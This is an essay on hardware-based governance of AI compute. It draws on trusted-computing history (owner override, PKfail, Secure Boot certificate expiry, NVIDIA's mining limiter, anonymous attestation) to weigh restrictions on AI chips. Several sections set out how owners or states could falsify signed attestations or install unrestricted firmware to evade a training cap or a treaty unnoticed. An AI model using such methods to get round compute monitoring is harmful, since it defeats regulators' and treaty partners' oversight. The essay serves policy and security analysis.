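Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital-rights campaigner, addressed the last row of the table in his 2012 talk *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*. He compared two ways of building a TPM, the security chip in a PC. In the "lockdown" version, the TPM comes with a set of trusted signing keys, and the computer won't run a boot loader unless it was signed with one of them. In the "certainty" version, the owner chooses which keys the TPM trusts. The TPM then reports who signed each boot loader it finds, and the owner decides what to run.

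Doctorow likened lockdown to Apple's iOS, which ran only code that Apple had approved. Android was closer to the other version because owners could tick a box and run anything, but they couldn't check before start-up that the code was what they thought it was. Doctorow called this freedom without certainty, and liked TPMs, provided that the owner chose the keys, because they made this check possible.

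Doctorow's contrast combines two separate design choices: who writes the list, and whether the machine blocks unlisted software or only reports it. A PC with Secure Boot falls between his versions, because it blocks software using a list that the maker and Microsoft wrote but the owner may rewrite. For an AI restriction, who writes the list matters more, because a chip that blocks work according to its owner's list restrains only the owner's employees and customers.

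Doctorow also described a machine under its owner's complete control. The owner would set a secret when first turning it on, and nobody without that secret could change the list of trusted parties. The owner could control the machine without writing or signing any software, because the power to choose the keyholders would be enough.

Even letting owners enrol their own keys leaves out people who use computers they don't own, as Doctorow pointed out, and much AI work happens on rented chips. If a cloud company could enrol its own key, control over the restrictions would move to that company, and the developer renting the chip would still have none.

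Doctorow allowed for exceptions. Aviation and nuclear regulators would probably want to be the only ones who hold the keys to the firmware in airliners and reactors. The precedent troubled him, but those industries already accept unannounced inspections, so the practice might not spread to ordinary computers. AI data centres are also large industrial sites, but they have no comparable tradition of inspection.

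### PKfail: a key that everyone had

The table above shows who is supposed to hold each power, which can differ from who actually holds it. In 2024 the security company Binarly reported an example, which it named PKfail. Companies that supply firmware to PC makers include a test platform key for engineers to use, and the PC maker should replace it with its own key before selling the machine. Some makers did not, and hundreds of products went on sale with test keys, even though some of the certificates contained the words "DO NOT TRUST".

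The private halves of some test keys had meanwhile become public. On machines that used those keys, anyone with a copy had the PC maker's authority over the whole hierarchy, including the power to name other keyholders. The PC maker was officially the keyholder but may never have had the private key.

Secure Boot could be on and checking signatures correctly on such a machine, so testing the check would not have revealed the problem, which was who had the key. The NSA therefore advises organisations to inspect the certificates inside new devices as well as confirm that Secure Boot is on. Buyers of AI chips, or governments relying on the chips under a treaty, would similarly have to read out the public keys from a sample of chips and compare them with the ones the keyholders have announced. They would also need evidence that nobody else had a copy of the private keys, which no inspection of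 a chip can provide.

Sharing keys across products makes such a mistake worse. NSA notes that a PC maker may use one platform key for a whole model or for everything it sells. Giving each machine its own key would limit the damage from a leaked key to one machine, but the maker would have to sign every change to the KEKs once per machine. For a fleet of 100,000 chips, each change would need 100,000 signatures instead of one.

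### The certificates that expired in 2026

PKfail gave power to people who should not have had it, whereas with the expiry of Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates, some of the parties that had power could not or did not use it.

Microsoft had issued the certificates in 2011, and every Windows PC with Secure Boot carried the same set. The one for Microsoft's KEK expired on 24 June 2026, the one for other companies' boot software on 27 June, and the one for Windows' own boot loader on 19 October. Microsoft had replacements ready from 2023. It could add new certificates to the allow list by itself with the old KEK. But a new KEK must be signed with the platform key, so Microsoft can't replace its own KEK alone, as its *Diving into Secure Boot* explains.

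Each PC maker therefore had to sign Microsoft's new KEK with its own platform key and send the result to Microsoft, which distributed it through Windows Update. If a maker had not done this, the update failed. Microsoft's *Understanding Secure Boot Events 1802 and 1803* (2026) refers owners of such PCs to the manufacturer. In February 2026, Arden White of Microsoft wrote that the company was still working with makers to "fill in as many PK signed KEKs as possible".

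In *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration*, Edge (2025) reported that Richard Hughes, who maintains a service that distributes firmware to Linux users, had warned that at least one manufacturer had lost the private half of its platform key. The company still formally owned the top of the key hierarchy, but it could no longer sign anything. Its machines would need a new platform key, a step Hughes called uncharted water. Another developer pointed out that nobody had ever carried out a KEK update, so firmware makers might have got the process wrong without noticing.

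In early testing on Linux, Hughes put the success rate at about 98% for KEK updates and 99% for the allow list. A 2% failure rate would affect 20,000 of every million PCs. In July 2026, after the first certificates had expired, Collins reported in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (2026) that Microsoft had blocked the update on some devices where it was failing. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) describes an administrator with about 700 HP laptops that accepted the new allow-list certificates but not the new KEK. Installing the latest firmware on a test machine did not fix the problem. HP had also removed some older models from its list of supported devices because their memory had no room for the new certificates. Dell had prepared earlier, shipping new machines with both sets of certificates since late 2024.

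Owners could sometimes fix a machine by hand. An administrator on Microsoft's forum described a Lenovo procedure that worked but, as far as they knew, required someone to be at each PC. That requirement stops a distant attacker from replacing the keys, but it also makes the owner's formal power laborious to use across thousands of machines.

Linux distributors had even less control, since they depended on Microsoft's signature and held no key in most PCs' firmware. According to *UEFI Secure Boot Certificates*, part of the documentation for the Linux firmware updater fwupd, new versions of Shim would carry only the new signature, so a PC without the new certificate would not run them. The fwupd developers took on distributing the makers' signed KEKs and Microsoft's new allow-list certificates, but they had no authority to create either.

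The PCs kept working despite this trouble. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that a PC without the new certificates still starts normally and installs ordinary Windows updates, but no longer receives new protection for the start-up process, including additions to the deny list. Firmware developers who commented on Edge's article explained that common PC firmware ignores the expiry date because a PC has no clock that an attacker can't reset. After the expiry, Microsoft could no longer change the rules on those machines, which kept running under the old ones.

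An AI chip, by contrast, would stop working when its operating licence expired, so a lost key, a faulty update or a maker that had lost interest would shut down working hardware. If renewals failed on 2% of chips, as those first KEK updates did on PCs, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 2,000. The real rate ought to be much lower, because AI chips are more uniform than PCs and their owners would renew licences routinely. But makers may stop supporting chips that are still in use, and Microsoft warns that PC makers may offer the necessary firmware only for devices still in support. A licensing scheme would need to specify who must keep signing licences for old chips, and for how long.

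### NVIDIA's mining limiter

NVIDIA has already put a usage restriction into its own chips and lost control of it. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers, the company announced that its GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. NVIDIA wrote the rule and signed the software, and its spokesman said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit.

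NVIDIA itself caused the first breach in March 2021, when it published a test version of its driver that lifted the limit on some cards. The company said that the driver had included code for internal development by mistake, and withdrew it, but people had already downloaded copies and nothing obliged them to update. NVIDIA then built a revised limit into cards it had yet to sell, which did not restrict customers who already had the earlier cards and the driver.

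The limit also made NVIDIA a target. In February 2022, thieves who had stolen the company's internal data demanded, among other things, that it remove the limit. They also leaked two of its code-signing certificates, which criminals then used to sign malware even though both had expired. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full mining speed. NVIDIA was still the only party entitled to change the limit, but anyone who wanted to avoid it now could. Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

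The limiter enforced a sales policy on consumer cards and had none of the tamper-responsive enclosures that flexHEG would use, so its defeat is weak evidence of how long a better-protected limit would last against outsiders. The March driver is more worrying for the AI proposals because it came from NVIDIA itself, and an enclosure only keeps out people who lack the keyholder's approval. Any organisation that develops a restriction will probably have an unrestricted version for testing, and one employee can release it by accident. A second signer from outside the company might have caught the mistake, but only if they had examined the driver.

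## The owner's key: should owners be able to override the chip?

NVIDIA lifted its own mining limit by accident, but owner override would let a machine's owner defeat a restriction deliberately, whatever the other keyholders wanted. Schoen proposed it in 2003 for home and office PCs, but the companies behind trusted computing did not adopt it. For AI chips, the arguments from that dispute lead to different conclusions depending on who owns the chip and who relies on its reports.

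### What the override would do

A TPM normally attests to the real values in its PCRs, the registers that record what software a PC has loaded. Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* proposed letting an owner who is physically present at the computer force the TPM to produce an attestation as if the PCRs contained values of the owner's choice.

Suppose a bank serves only customers who use its own program, and a customer prefers a rival's. The bank sends a nonce and asks for an attestation. Normally the TPM would sign the nonce together with PCR values that show the customer is running the rival's program. With override, the customer can have the TPM sign the values that the bank's program would have produced instead. The signature is genuine and the nonce is fresh, so the bank cannot detect the substitution.

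To use the feature, a person would need the owner's credentials, which an employee using a company PC would not have. They would also have to be at the machine, which the hardware would confirm through a physical action that software can't imitate, so a virus could not trigger the override. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* quotes an earlier sketch in which Schoen pointed out that trusted computing designs already required such a check for other purposes. That sketch would also have let owners read data that a program had sealed, while the 2003 proposal covers only attestation.

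Override differs from several things that owners could already do or that critics wanted:

| What happens | What the bank receives | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|
| The TPM attests normally | A signed report of the real software | What the customer is running |
| The customer switches the TPM off, or refuses to attest | No report | That this customer is withholding one |
| Manufacturers remove attestation from all PCs | No report from anyone | Nothing, and no customer looks suspicious |
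| The customer uses override | A signed report of software that the customer chose | Nothing certain, unless it trusts the customer |

Intel's draft policy for LaGrande, its trusted computing hardware, promised that owners could choose whether to turn the features on. Schoen (2003), in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, replied that nobody would say a buyer controls a computer merely because she can switch it on and off. Schoen wanted owners to decide what an attestation contains, as well as whether to give one.

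Nikita Borisov suggested an alternative to override, "owner gets key", in which the owner receives a copy of the private key that signs attestations and can then sign any report on any computer. Schoen regarded the two as functionally similar, but they differ when a chip has to prove its location.

Neither scheme changes what a machine can run. The TPM in a 2003 PC recorded software but never blocked it, so only an accurate report could cause trouble for the owner. A machine that blocks unsigned firmware would still block it after the owner falsified the report.

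### Schoen's argument

The case for override rests on four claims.

1. *Owners and the parties who ask for attestations sometimes want different things.* A bank and its customer both want to know if a virus has altered the customer's browser. But Microsoft's MSN website once briefly refused to serve people who used other companies' browsers, and those people had no reason to help it identify them.

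2. *Uncertainty about their software protects owners.* The people whom MSN turned away told their browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's, and got in. Schoen compared this with the secret ballot, borrowing from the economist Thomas Schelling. A voter who can't prove how she voted is safe from threats and bribes, because nobody can tell whether she complied. Likewise, a company can't punish people for using software it dislikes if it can't find out what they use.

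3. *Attestation ends the uncertainty.* The owner can still refuse to attest, but refusal looks suspicious, and Schoen doubted that it would be a real choice once important services demanded a report.

4. *Override brings the uncertainty back without hiding intruders.* If a virus changes the browser, the owner doesn't know about it and so has no reason to override, and the attestation reveals the change. If the owner changed the browser deliberately, she can conceal it. The report therefore shows whether anything has changed without the owner's knowledge.

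Schoen concluded that manufacturers should build in the override, but acknowledged its drawbacks. A player could cheat in an online game by running an altered copy of the program while attesting to an unaltered one. Projects such as SETI@home, which sent pieces of a large calculation to volunteers' PCs, could not use attestation to make sure that volunteers returned honest results. Employers could still enforce policies on their own machines, but "paternalist" measures, which protect people from their own mistakes, would remain difficult. Schoen thought these drawbacks acceptable because PCs had never offered such protections.

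Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, was an early supporter of the proposal. In a short Princeton CITP post, *Fixing Trusted Computing*, he called override a tweak that would largely eliminate owners' loss of control over their computers and keep most of the security benefits. The post did not examine the drawbacks.

### Is an attestation worth anything if the owner can fake it?

Within days, the blog Unlimited Freedom, which defended trusted computing, published a reply, *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003). It praised Schoen's accuracy but said his remedy made no sense. It compared override to fixing the limitations of cryptographic certificates by letting anyone forge them, and suggested that Schoen should simply have asked for attestation to be removed. This objection disputes the fourth claim, that override leaves something useful behind.

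In *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card* (December 2003), the Berkeley cryptographer David Wagner distinguished *owner-directed* attestation, which convinces a machine's owner, from *third-party-directed* attestation, which convinces somebody else. An administrator who wants to check that her servers are running the right software needs only the first kind. Override takes away only third-party-directed attestation, because an owner has no motive to deceive herself.

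Wagner (2003), in *example*, considered some uses that another mailing list member had proposed. Companies wanted to check whether anyone had modified their public kiosks and whether staff had installed spyware on office PCs. Owner-directed attestation was enough for both. A third use, in which a customer checks the server that stores her backups, was harder. Wagner asked why she would send sensitive files to administrators she didn't trust. That is sensible advice, but she wanted attestation so that she wouldn't have to trust them.

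Schoen then found a flaw in override himself. Schoen (2003), in *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card*, described an attack on a bank and a customer who trust each other fully:

1. An attacker plants an altered browser on the customer's PC. It secretly connects to the attacker's computer instead of the bank's.
2. The customer tries to visit the bank. The attacker opens a separate connection to the bank and poses as the customer.
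3. The bank sends a nonce and asks for an attestation. The attacker passes the request on.
4. The customer's TPM signs an honest report, which reveals the altered browser. The attacker throws it away.
5. The attacker, who is the rightful owner of another PC, uses override there to sign the bank's nonce with the values of a clean machine.
6. The bank finds a genuine TPM signature and the expected values, and lets the attacker in.

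Step 5 works only with override, because otherwise the attacker's TPM would reveal the attacker's software. The customer's honesty doesn't help, since the bank cannot tell whose TPM signed the report. The bank can prevent this by finding out in advance, through a separate channel, which TPM belongs to which customer. Schoen thought this extra work was worth accepting to have TPMs that nobody can turn against their owners, and was not sure that anyone could avoid it.

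Unlimited Freedom was therefore right that a report from an unknown machine proves almost nothing once any owner can override the chip. But if the recipient knows the machine and trusts its owner, the report is still good evidence that nobody else has tampered with the machine.

### What should we compare trusted computing with?

Unlimited Freedom also disputed the claim that uncertainty protects owners. It said Schoen had assumed that, without attestation, companies would offer all the same services on better terms. But some services might not be profitable until a provider can be sure what software its customers use. The right comparison would then be between having many services, some of them restrictive, and having fewer. People who disliked a restrictive service could decline it and be no worse off.

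This argument works only for services that don't exist yet. If a film studio rents nothing to PC owners because it fears copying, a restrictive rental service adds to their options. But most of Schoen's examples were services people already used, such as bank websites, instant messaging and file servers. The comments to Intel pointed out that users of unusual software could lose access to such services because *other* people chose to adopt attestation. So the answer depends on which services would have required attestations. Nobody could know that in 2003, and it was never tested at scale on PCs.

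### Bechtold's objections

Stefan Bechtold, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, accepted Schoen's worry about owners but doubted the remedy. In *Owner Override*, he called it both under-inclusive and over-inclusive, and said it might be illegal.

The override that Schoen published is too narrow because a company can tie customers to its own program without attestation. The company gives the approved program a secret, which the program keeps in sealed storage where other software can't read it. The company's servers then deal only with programs that know the secret. Even if an owner faked the PCR values in a report, a rival's program still couldn't read the secret. Unlimited Freedom had also blamed sealed storage for this problem. Schoen's earlier sketch, which let owners read sealed data, would have met the objection better than the published version.

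Owner override is too broad because it affects every service that has to identify its users' software and expects some of those users to be malicious. Digital rights management (DRM), the copy protection used for films and music, is one such service. Schoen was happy to see DRM fail, while Bechtold was critical of it but not ready to ban it from trusted computing. In *Owner Override and Distributed Computing*, Bechtold (2003) gave distributed computing as another example, because a project needs to identify and exclude malicious participants. Schoen had already conceded this drawback, but the two disagreed about how much it mattered.

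Bechtold noted that the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) and the European Copyright Directive restrict the circumvention of copy protection, and that criminal law might also forbid some uses of override. A commenter on Felten's post had asked why owners needed the manufacturers' help, since hobbyists would soon sell parts that faked the reports. Someone replied in the same thread that such parts might themselves violate the DMCA, that hardware attacks are expensive, and that later chips could resist them. An official override would spare owners from having to modify their hardware, but it would not settle whether they could lawfully use it to obtain a film.

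Bechtold's alternative was a legal rule that would let companies demand true reports but use them only for security. In *Owner Override III*, Bechtold (2004) also discusses a compromise by Klaus Kursawe and Christian Stüble. In their scheme, the owner's computer sends the bank two sets of values. The owner chooses the first set, which anyone can read. The second set is true, but the computer encrypts it with the public key of the TPM's manufacturer. The bank serves the customer without knowing what software she uses. If money later goes missing and she sues, the manufacturer can decrypt the true values, and she bears the loss if she was using an unsupported program.

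Bechtold doubted that finding out afterwards would always be enough. A studio gains little from proving later that it sent a film to a copying program. The compromise also makes the manufacturer a new keyholder, who could decrypt every report with or without a lawsuit.

### IBM's rebuttal, and the objection from business

A year before Schoen's proposal, David Safford of IBM Research defended the TPM against critics who thought it existed to enforce DRM. *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002) gave his personal views, not IBM's. He thought DRM was "stupid", but argued that condemning a security chip for one bad application was like banning encryption because terrorists can use it.

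The stronger part of the rebuttal was technical. The TPM chip ran no software and could not stop any from running. Its designers meant it to protect the owner's data from outside attack, and did not try to make it withstand an owner with laboratory equipment. Owners could disable it in the firmware menus, and on IBM's machines they could also unplug it. Nobody could prove to a stranger that a chip was genuine unless someone had recorded its built-in key, and IBM had never recorded any because no customer had asked it to.

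If all that was true, attestation had not ended anyone's uncertainty in 2002, which weakens Schoen's third claim. But Safford was describing the products of the time, and Schoen was worried about what companies would do with the design later. Most of Safford's reassurances no longer hold for AI chips. NVIDIA now certifies a key in each data-centre GPU, and flexHEG's enclosure could disable the chip if its owner broke into it. Safford's best evidence that the TPM was not meant to restrain owners was its weak physical protection. By that test, flexHEG is meant to restrain them, and its designers are open about this.

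The companies in the Trusted Computing Group objected that owners sometimes want restrictions they can't override, and this objection matters more for AI. For example, one business might share trade secrets with another on condition that the recipient's computers prevent copying. If the recipient can override that restriction, its promise is less reliable, and the first business may not share the secrets at all.

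Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, looked for designs that would let organisations rely on each other's machines without giving every website the same power over the public. In one design, only parties that had registered with each other beforehand, through an independent certifier, would be able to trust a TPM's attestations.

Another, "slow attestation", would make reports take a lot of computation to check. The TPM adds a secret random number, the salt, to the PCR values before signing them, and the verifier has to try possible salts until one fits the signature. With a 40-bit salt, this takes about 550 billion (2³⁹) attempts on average, or about nine minutes on a computer that makes a billion attempts a second. A business that checks a partner's server once a month could easily wait that long, but a website checking a million visitors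 a day would need more than 6,000 such computers running constantly. A rich company could afford them, and could divide the search for one salt among many machines, so Schoen preferred puzzles whose steps have to be done one after another.

### How the dispute ended

At the end of 2003, Schoen reported that no vendor had shown much interest in override or in "owner gets key". Some had objected that criminals might trick people into using such a feature, and that nobody had yet designed an interface to prevent this. Schoen thought these objections were fair.

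The Trusted Computing Group published principles for good practice instead. The 2004 draft referred to enforcing "the owner's security policy", and Schoen asked the group to build a technology that actually did so. The group's summary of the later versions, from 2011, lists "owner control" among its goals. The principles were voluntary, and the group had no means of enforcing them, according to the 2004 draft.

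CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* reported that Microsoft was dropping NGSCB, its part of the programme, because customers and software firms did not want to rewrite their programs. Mario Juarez, the product manager CRN had cited, then told reporters at a Microsoft conference that the project was "alive and kicking", according to eWEEK's *Microsoft* (2004). A year later, Schoen (2005) reported from the same annual conference that the next version of Windows would include neither NGSCB nor support for remote attestation. Microsoft kept disk encryption with the TPM, which Schoen did not object to because it placed no new restrictions on authorised users.

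PC owners thus kept most of the uncertainty that Schoen wanted to protect because software firms declined to do the extra work, even though no one had adopted override. Owners of AI chips may not keep it. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already support attestation, and a government could use it without persuading thousands of software companies to rewrite their products.

### Override on an AI chip

A restriction on AI can depend on a report that the chip signs, a rule that the chip enforces, or both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Schoen's override falsifies reports, so it would defeat verification and any licence that an authority grants based on a report. It would not remove a training cap from a chip's firmware, because secure boot would still require the right signature. It also would not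 affect Petrie's proposed embedded off-switch, which checks for a licence and reports nothing about software.

To escape those restrictions, an owner would need a *wider override*, which is the power to install any ruleset they choose, or to license the chip without anyone else's consent. Like Schoen's proposal, it rests on the idea that a computer should not enforce policies against its owner. Whether either kind of override makes sense depends on the owner.

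### A company guarding its own cluster

Suppose a company with 10,000 GPUs fears that intruders might install altered firmware and copy its models. Its security team collects an attestation from every GPU each day and compares the values with the expected ones, which is Wagner's owner-directed attestation on a larger scale. Override does no harm here because an intruder on the network has neither the owner's credentials nor physical access to the machine, so the report will show the altered firmware. The company can also record each GPU's public key on delivery, so an attacker can't substitute a report from another GPU, and Schoen's attack on the bank would fail.

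But physical presence gives less protection in a data centre than in a home. Dozens of technicians and contractors may have access to the racks, so security depends almost entirely on the credentials. A dishonest employee who had them could make a compromised GPU look clean to the security team. The company could require two people to approve each override, or record every use in a log that the person at the machine can't erase.

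The company has another reason to want control over its chips. In his 2024 Pluralistic essay *Demon-haunted computers are back, baby*, Doctorow argued that systems which treat the owner as an attacker work well but fail badly. His example was Pixiefail, a set of flaws in firmware that many data-centre machines use to start up over a network. Malicious code that gets into the firmware can hide from every program the owner runs, and the design that keeps the owner out then protects the intruder. A flexHEG guarantee processor would have access to everything that enters or leaves an AI chip, so an intruder there could do great damage. Petrie and colleagues would ideally make the processor open source. Owners could then examine its design for flaws, but they would still need someone else to sign any fix.

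### A data-centre owner under a training cap

Suppose the law forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a developer that owns its data centre wants to do a run of 10²⁷. If the chips only report, the developer completes the run and uses override to attest to a total of 9 × 10²⁵, so the regulator receives a false number with a valid signature. If the chips enforce the cap, the developer uses the wider override to install a ruleset without the cap.

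Schoen's first three claims are all true of this developer. Its interests differ from the regulator's, uncertainty would protect it, and attestation removes the uncertainty. The argument fails because it also depends on the claim that the owner's interest should win, which Schoen hardly needed to defend for PCs. When somebody used a rival's browser, the bank or MSN lost at most some influence over a customer. If a large training run is dangerous, it endangers people who have no dealings with the developer. A developer training one of the largest models in the world is more like a legislator than a voter. Voters have a secret ballot so that nobody can intimidate them, while legislators mostly vote in public because other people have to live under their decisions.

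Schoen's defence of what an override gives up doesn't apply to AI chips either. They have no training cap today, so an override would remove nothing they now do, but the people who want a cap see the lack of one as the problem. In *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card* (2004), Wagner argued that third-party attestation "seems to have few significant uses", though he agreed that arguments of that form have usually lost. A cap on training is one of the uses he had not considered.

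Doctorow argued in 2012 that owners should control their machines partly because the people who write the rules can't foresee every situation, and whoever is on the spot may know better. For example, a chip that miscounts might halt a harmless run, and the owner might be the first to notice. Owners need a quick way to appeal such mistakes, or an override that they can't keep secret. A chip could let its owner lift the cap but sign a permanent record of the override, so that the regulator would find out. Owners would lose the concealment that Schoen wanted, and the chip would no longer enforce the cap but only let the regulator verify whether the owner had kept to it.

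How well that would work depends on whether the owner minds being caught. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to get away with it, from overt ones, who will break a promise openly. A visible override deters covert adversaries, but overt ones would use it as soon as they decided to break the cap, and would willingly pay the fine.

The compromise by Kursawe and Stüble has the same limit. A developer could show competitors and customers any values it liked, but a regulator taking the manufacturer's role could decrypt the true ones. The developer would have privacy from everyone except the regulator, and it still could not get around the cap.

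### A state that has signed a treaty

Several states might agree to cap training or to declare where all their AI chips are. The objection from the Trusted Computing Group's members would then apply to states as it does to businesses. Each state accepts restrictions because the others do, and an override would let any of them break the agreement while appearing to keep it. Requiring physical presence would not prevent this, because a government can send officials to the data centre or order the chips' owner to cooperate.

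*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers chips that attest to their location, and suggests fitting flexHEG devices beside existing chips. It estimates that development would take one to two years, and production and fitting another year. For location checks, the difference between override and "owner gets key" is important. In a check that times the chip's replies to pings from a landmark, an owner with Schoen's override could falsify the chip's report about its software, but could not make the reply reach the landmark sooner than the distance allows. An owner with a copy of the key could put it in an ordinary computer next to the landmark, answer every ping from there, and move the chip anywhere. A treaty that relied only on location might therefore still work if owners had the override, but would fail if they held the keys.

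Whether or not owners can override the chip, the retrofit depends on inspectors finding each chip, because they need temporary access to it. A state that meant to cheat would leave some chips undeclared.

A government would also have a serious reason to refuse chips it could not override. Other states might use the restrictions to stop its computers during a crisis, when it needed them most. A visible override would partly address this concern, since a state could openly remove the restrictions, much as it might announce that it was leaving the treaty. The others would know that it had left, but they could no longer stop its training run. States that wanted to prevent the run would have to offer some other protection instead of an override, such as a minimum level of computing that no later rule could take away.

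### A person with one graphics card

An individual who owns a single consumer GPU is closest to the owner whom Schoen had in mind. Suppose that the card performs 10¹⁴ operations a second. To reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations it would have to run for

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹² seconds,

or about 32,000 years. An override on this card is no threat to the cap. Without one, the owner would be exposed to everything that worried Schoen, including websites, games and software publishers that refuse to deal with a machine whose software they dislike.

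The simplest solution is to leave the restriction off consumer cards, so that their owners have nothing to override. The location requirements in the Chip Security Act's June 2026 text cover exported data-centre chips, and flexHEG's designers intend it only for frontier AI. But companies can buy consumer cards too. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 130,000 cards of this speed, working at full capacity and with connections fast enough to train one model together. A law could cover anyone who assembles a cluster that large, whatever the type of chip, without restricting people who own a single card.

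A rule about *using* models could reach a single card, though. Under controlled deployment, for example, a developer's model runs only on devices with a safeguard, such as a filter on its answers. If consumer cards could receive such models, an owner with an override could falsely attest that the filter was in place, obtain the model and run it unfiltered. Even one such owner might then copy the model and pass it on to others. DRM has the same problem with films, and Bechtold's doubt about finding out afterwards applies fully here. A developer who thought the model dangerous would have to keep it off consumer cards or accept that owners could not override those cards.

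### When the owner is not the user

Schoen mostly wrote about people who owned the computers they used. The report made an exception for employees, whose employer would have the override and could keep enforcing its policies against them. Renting similarly separates the owner from the user, since a cloud company owns the computer and a developer uses it.

Wagner considered a machine that several programmers share. He argued that if they don't trust its owner, attestation won't help, since the owner of a machine can always get round its security. If they do trust the owner, owner-directed attestation is enough. That was reasonable for PCs in 2004. But some AI chips now have trusted execution environments, so customers don't have to trust the cloud company. They rely on an attestation that the protection is on. A cloud company with an override could produce that attestation with the protection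 off, and read the customer's model.

Giving the override to the customer instead would protect the customer from the cloud company's demands. It would also let the customer report a run of 10²⁷ operations as 10²⁵ to both the cloud company and a regulator. Most developers that rent chips have more to fear from someone copying their models than from a training cap they will never reach, so they would have good reason to prefer chips that the owner cannot override.

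## Attestation and privacy: what the chip reveals, and whether owners can refuse

If the owner of a chip cannot falsify its reports, the owner's privacy depends on what the reports contain and who can link them. An early complaint about trusted computing was that the signatures on these reports could be used to track people. Every TPM has a unique key pair, the endorsement key, which identifies it as genuine. Suppose a woman visits her bank, a pharmacy and a political forum from one PC, and each asks for an attestation. If the TPM signed all three reports with its endorsement key, the three could compare records, and the forum could learn her name even though she never gave it. Schoen pointed out that cookies, the small files websites use to recognise visitors, are less dangerous in this respect. Even if all the websites conspire to follow a user, she can delete her cookies and start again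 as a stranger, but she can't delete a key inside a chip.

### The privacy CA

Giving every TPM the same key would make them indistinguishable. The IBM cryptographer Jan Camenisch, in *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms*, explains why this would fail: once somebody extracted the key from one TPM and published it, nobody could tell a real TPM from a fake. The first TPM design therefore used an intermediary, the privacy certification authority or "privacy CA", which vouches for machines without naming them:

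1. The TPM generates a new key pair, called an attestation identity key.
2. It sends the public half to the privacy CA and uses its endorsement key to show that the request is genuine.
3. The privacy CA finds the endorsement key on its list of real TPMs and issues a certificate for the new key.
4. The TPM signs its report to the bank with the new key and attaches the certificate.

The bank learns that a genuine TPM signed the report, but only the privacy CA knows which one. If the TPM uses a different key for each website, the websites can't recognize it by comparing keys. The privacy CA can also deal with compromised TPMs by removing a stolen endorsement key from its list, or by treating a key as suspect if it requests far too many certificates.

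Critics expected privacy CAs to fail. A privacy CA takes part in every transaction, so it must always be online, yet it must be as secure as an authority that normally works offline. If it colludes with a website or its records leak, users lose their anonymity. Camenisch thought it unclear who would offer such a service. Unlimited Freedom, which otherwise defended trusted computing, wrote that privacy CAs were "obviously never going to work" and predicted that companies would give up and let the system compromise privacy. Schoen objected that websites choose which privacy CAs to accept, so a website could accept only those that protected users badly.

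### Direct anonymous attestation

Version 1.2 of the TPM specification added an alternative, *direct anonymous attestation* (DAA), which Camenisch had helped design. An issuer admits each TPM to a group once, and the TPM can then prove to anyone that it belongs without revealing which member it is.

The issuer's public key consists of a number *n* and three further numbers, *R*, *S* and *Z*. Joining the group works as follows:

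1. The TPM picks a secret number *f*, which it never discloses.
2. It picks a random number *w* and computes *U* = *R*ᶠ*S*ʷ mod *n*. This commits the TPM to *f*, while *w* keeps *f* hidden.
3. It sends *U* to the issuer, together with proof that it holds a valid endorsement key.
4. The issuer picks a random prime *e* and a random number *x*, and computes *A*, the *e*-th root of *Z* ÷ (*US*ˣ) mod *n*. Only the issuer can take this root, because only the issuer knows the prime factors of *n*.

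With *v* = *w* + *x*, the TPM now has numbers that satisfy

*A*ᵉ*R*ᶠ*S*ᵛ = *Z* mod *n*,

and the issuer has signed *f* without learning it. (The real scheme splits *f* into two parts, which makes the signing faster.)

Showing these numbers to the bank would prove membership, but it would also identify the TPM. The TPM instead gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it holds numbers that fit the equation without revealing them. It also sends a pseudonym, *N* = *b*ᶠ mod *p*, where *b* is a base that can vary and *p* is a fixed prime, and proves that the pseudonym and the equation use the same *f*.

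A small example shows how such a proof can work. Let *p* = 23, *b* = 2 and *f* = 7, so that *N* = 2⁷ mod 23 = 13. To prove that it holds *f*, the TPM picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16. The bank replies with a challenge, say 3, and the TPM answers 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. The bank then checks that 2²⁵ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder, 8, when divided by 23. The answer doesn't reveal *f*, because the bank doesn't know the random 4, and an impostor without *f* could not have prepared for an unpredictable challenge. Numbers this small would let anyone find *f* by trial, so the numbers used in practice are far larger. The full proof treats *A*, *e* and *v* in a similar way, and the TPM computes the challenge with a hash so that it can produce the proof by itself.

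The base determines whether two signatures can be linked. If the TPM picks a random base each time, *N* changes and nobody can connect the signatures. If it derives the base from a name that the website supplies, *N* is the same on every visit. Suppose the bank's name gives the base 2 and the pharmacy's gives 3. The bank then sees *N* = 2⁷ mod 23 = 13, and the pharmacy sees *N* = 3⁷ mod 23 = 2. Each can recognise a returning customer, but they can't match their records without finding *f*. If a website changes the name it supplies every day, its pseudonyms last one day.

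Unlinkable signatures make fraud harder to detect. If someone publishes a stolen *f*, any website can compute *b*ᶠ and reject signatures that match, whatever the base. But a thief might keep *f* private and load it into thousands of fake TPMs. A website would notice only if the same pseudonym turned up too often, which requires a fixed base. Because websites would want this check, Camenisch concluded that DAA gave honest users less privacy than a privacy CA, which can issue a new certificate for every transaction.

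His remedy separates the frequency check from the purchase. The TPM first signs with a fixed base, and the website checks how often that pseudonym has appeared. If the number is acceptable, the website issues a single-use anonymous certificate. The TPM later presents this certificate with a random base, so the website cannot link the purchase to the earlier check. The remedy needs no change to the TPM hardware.

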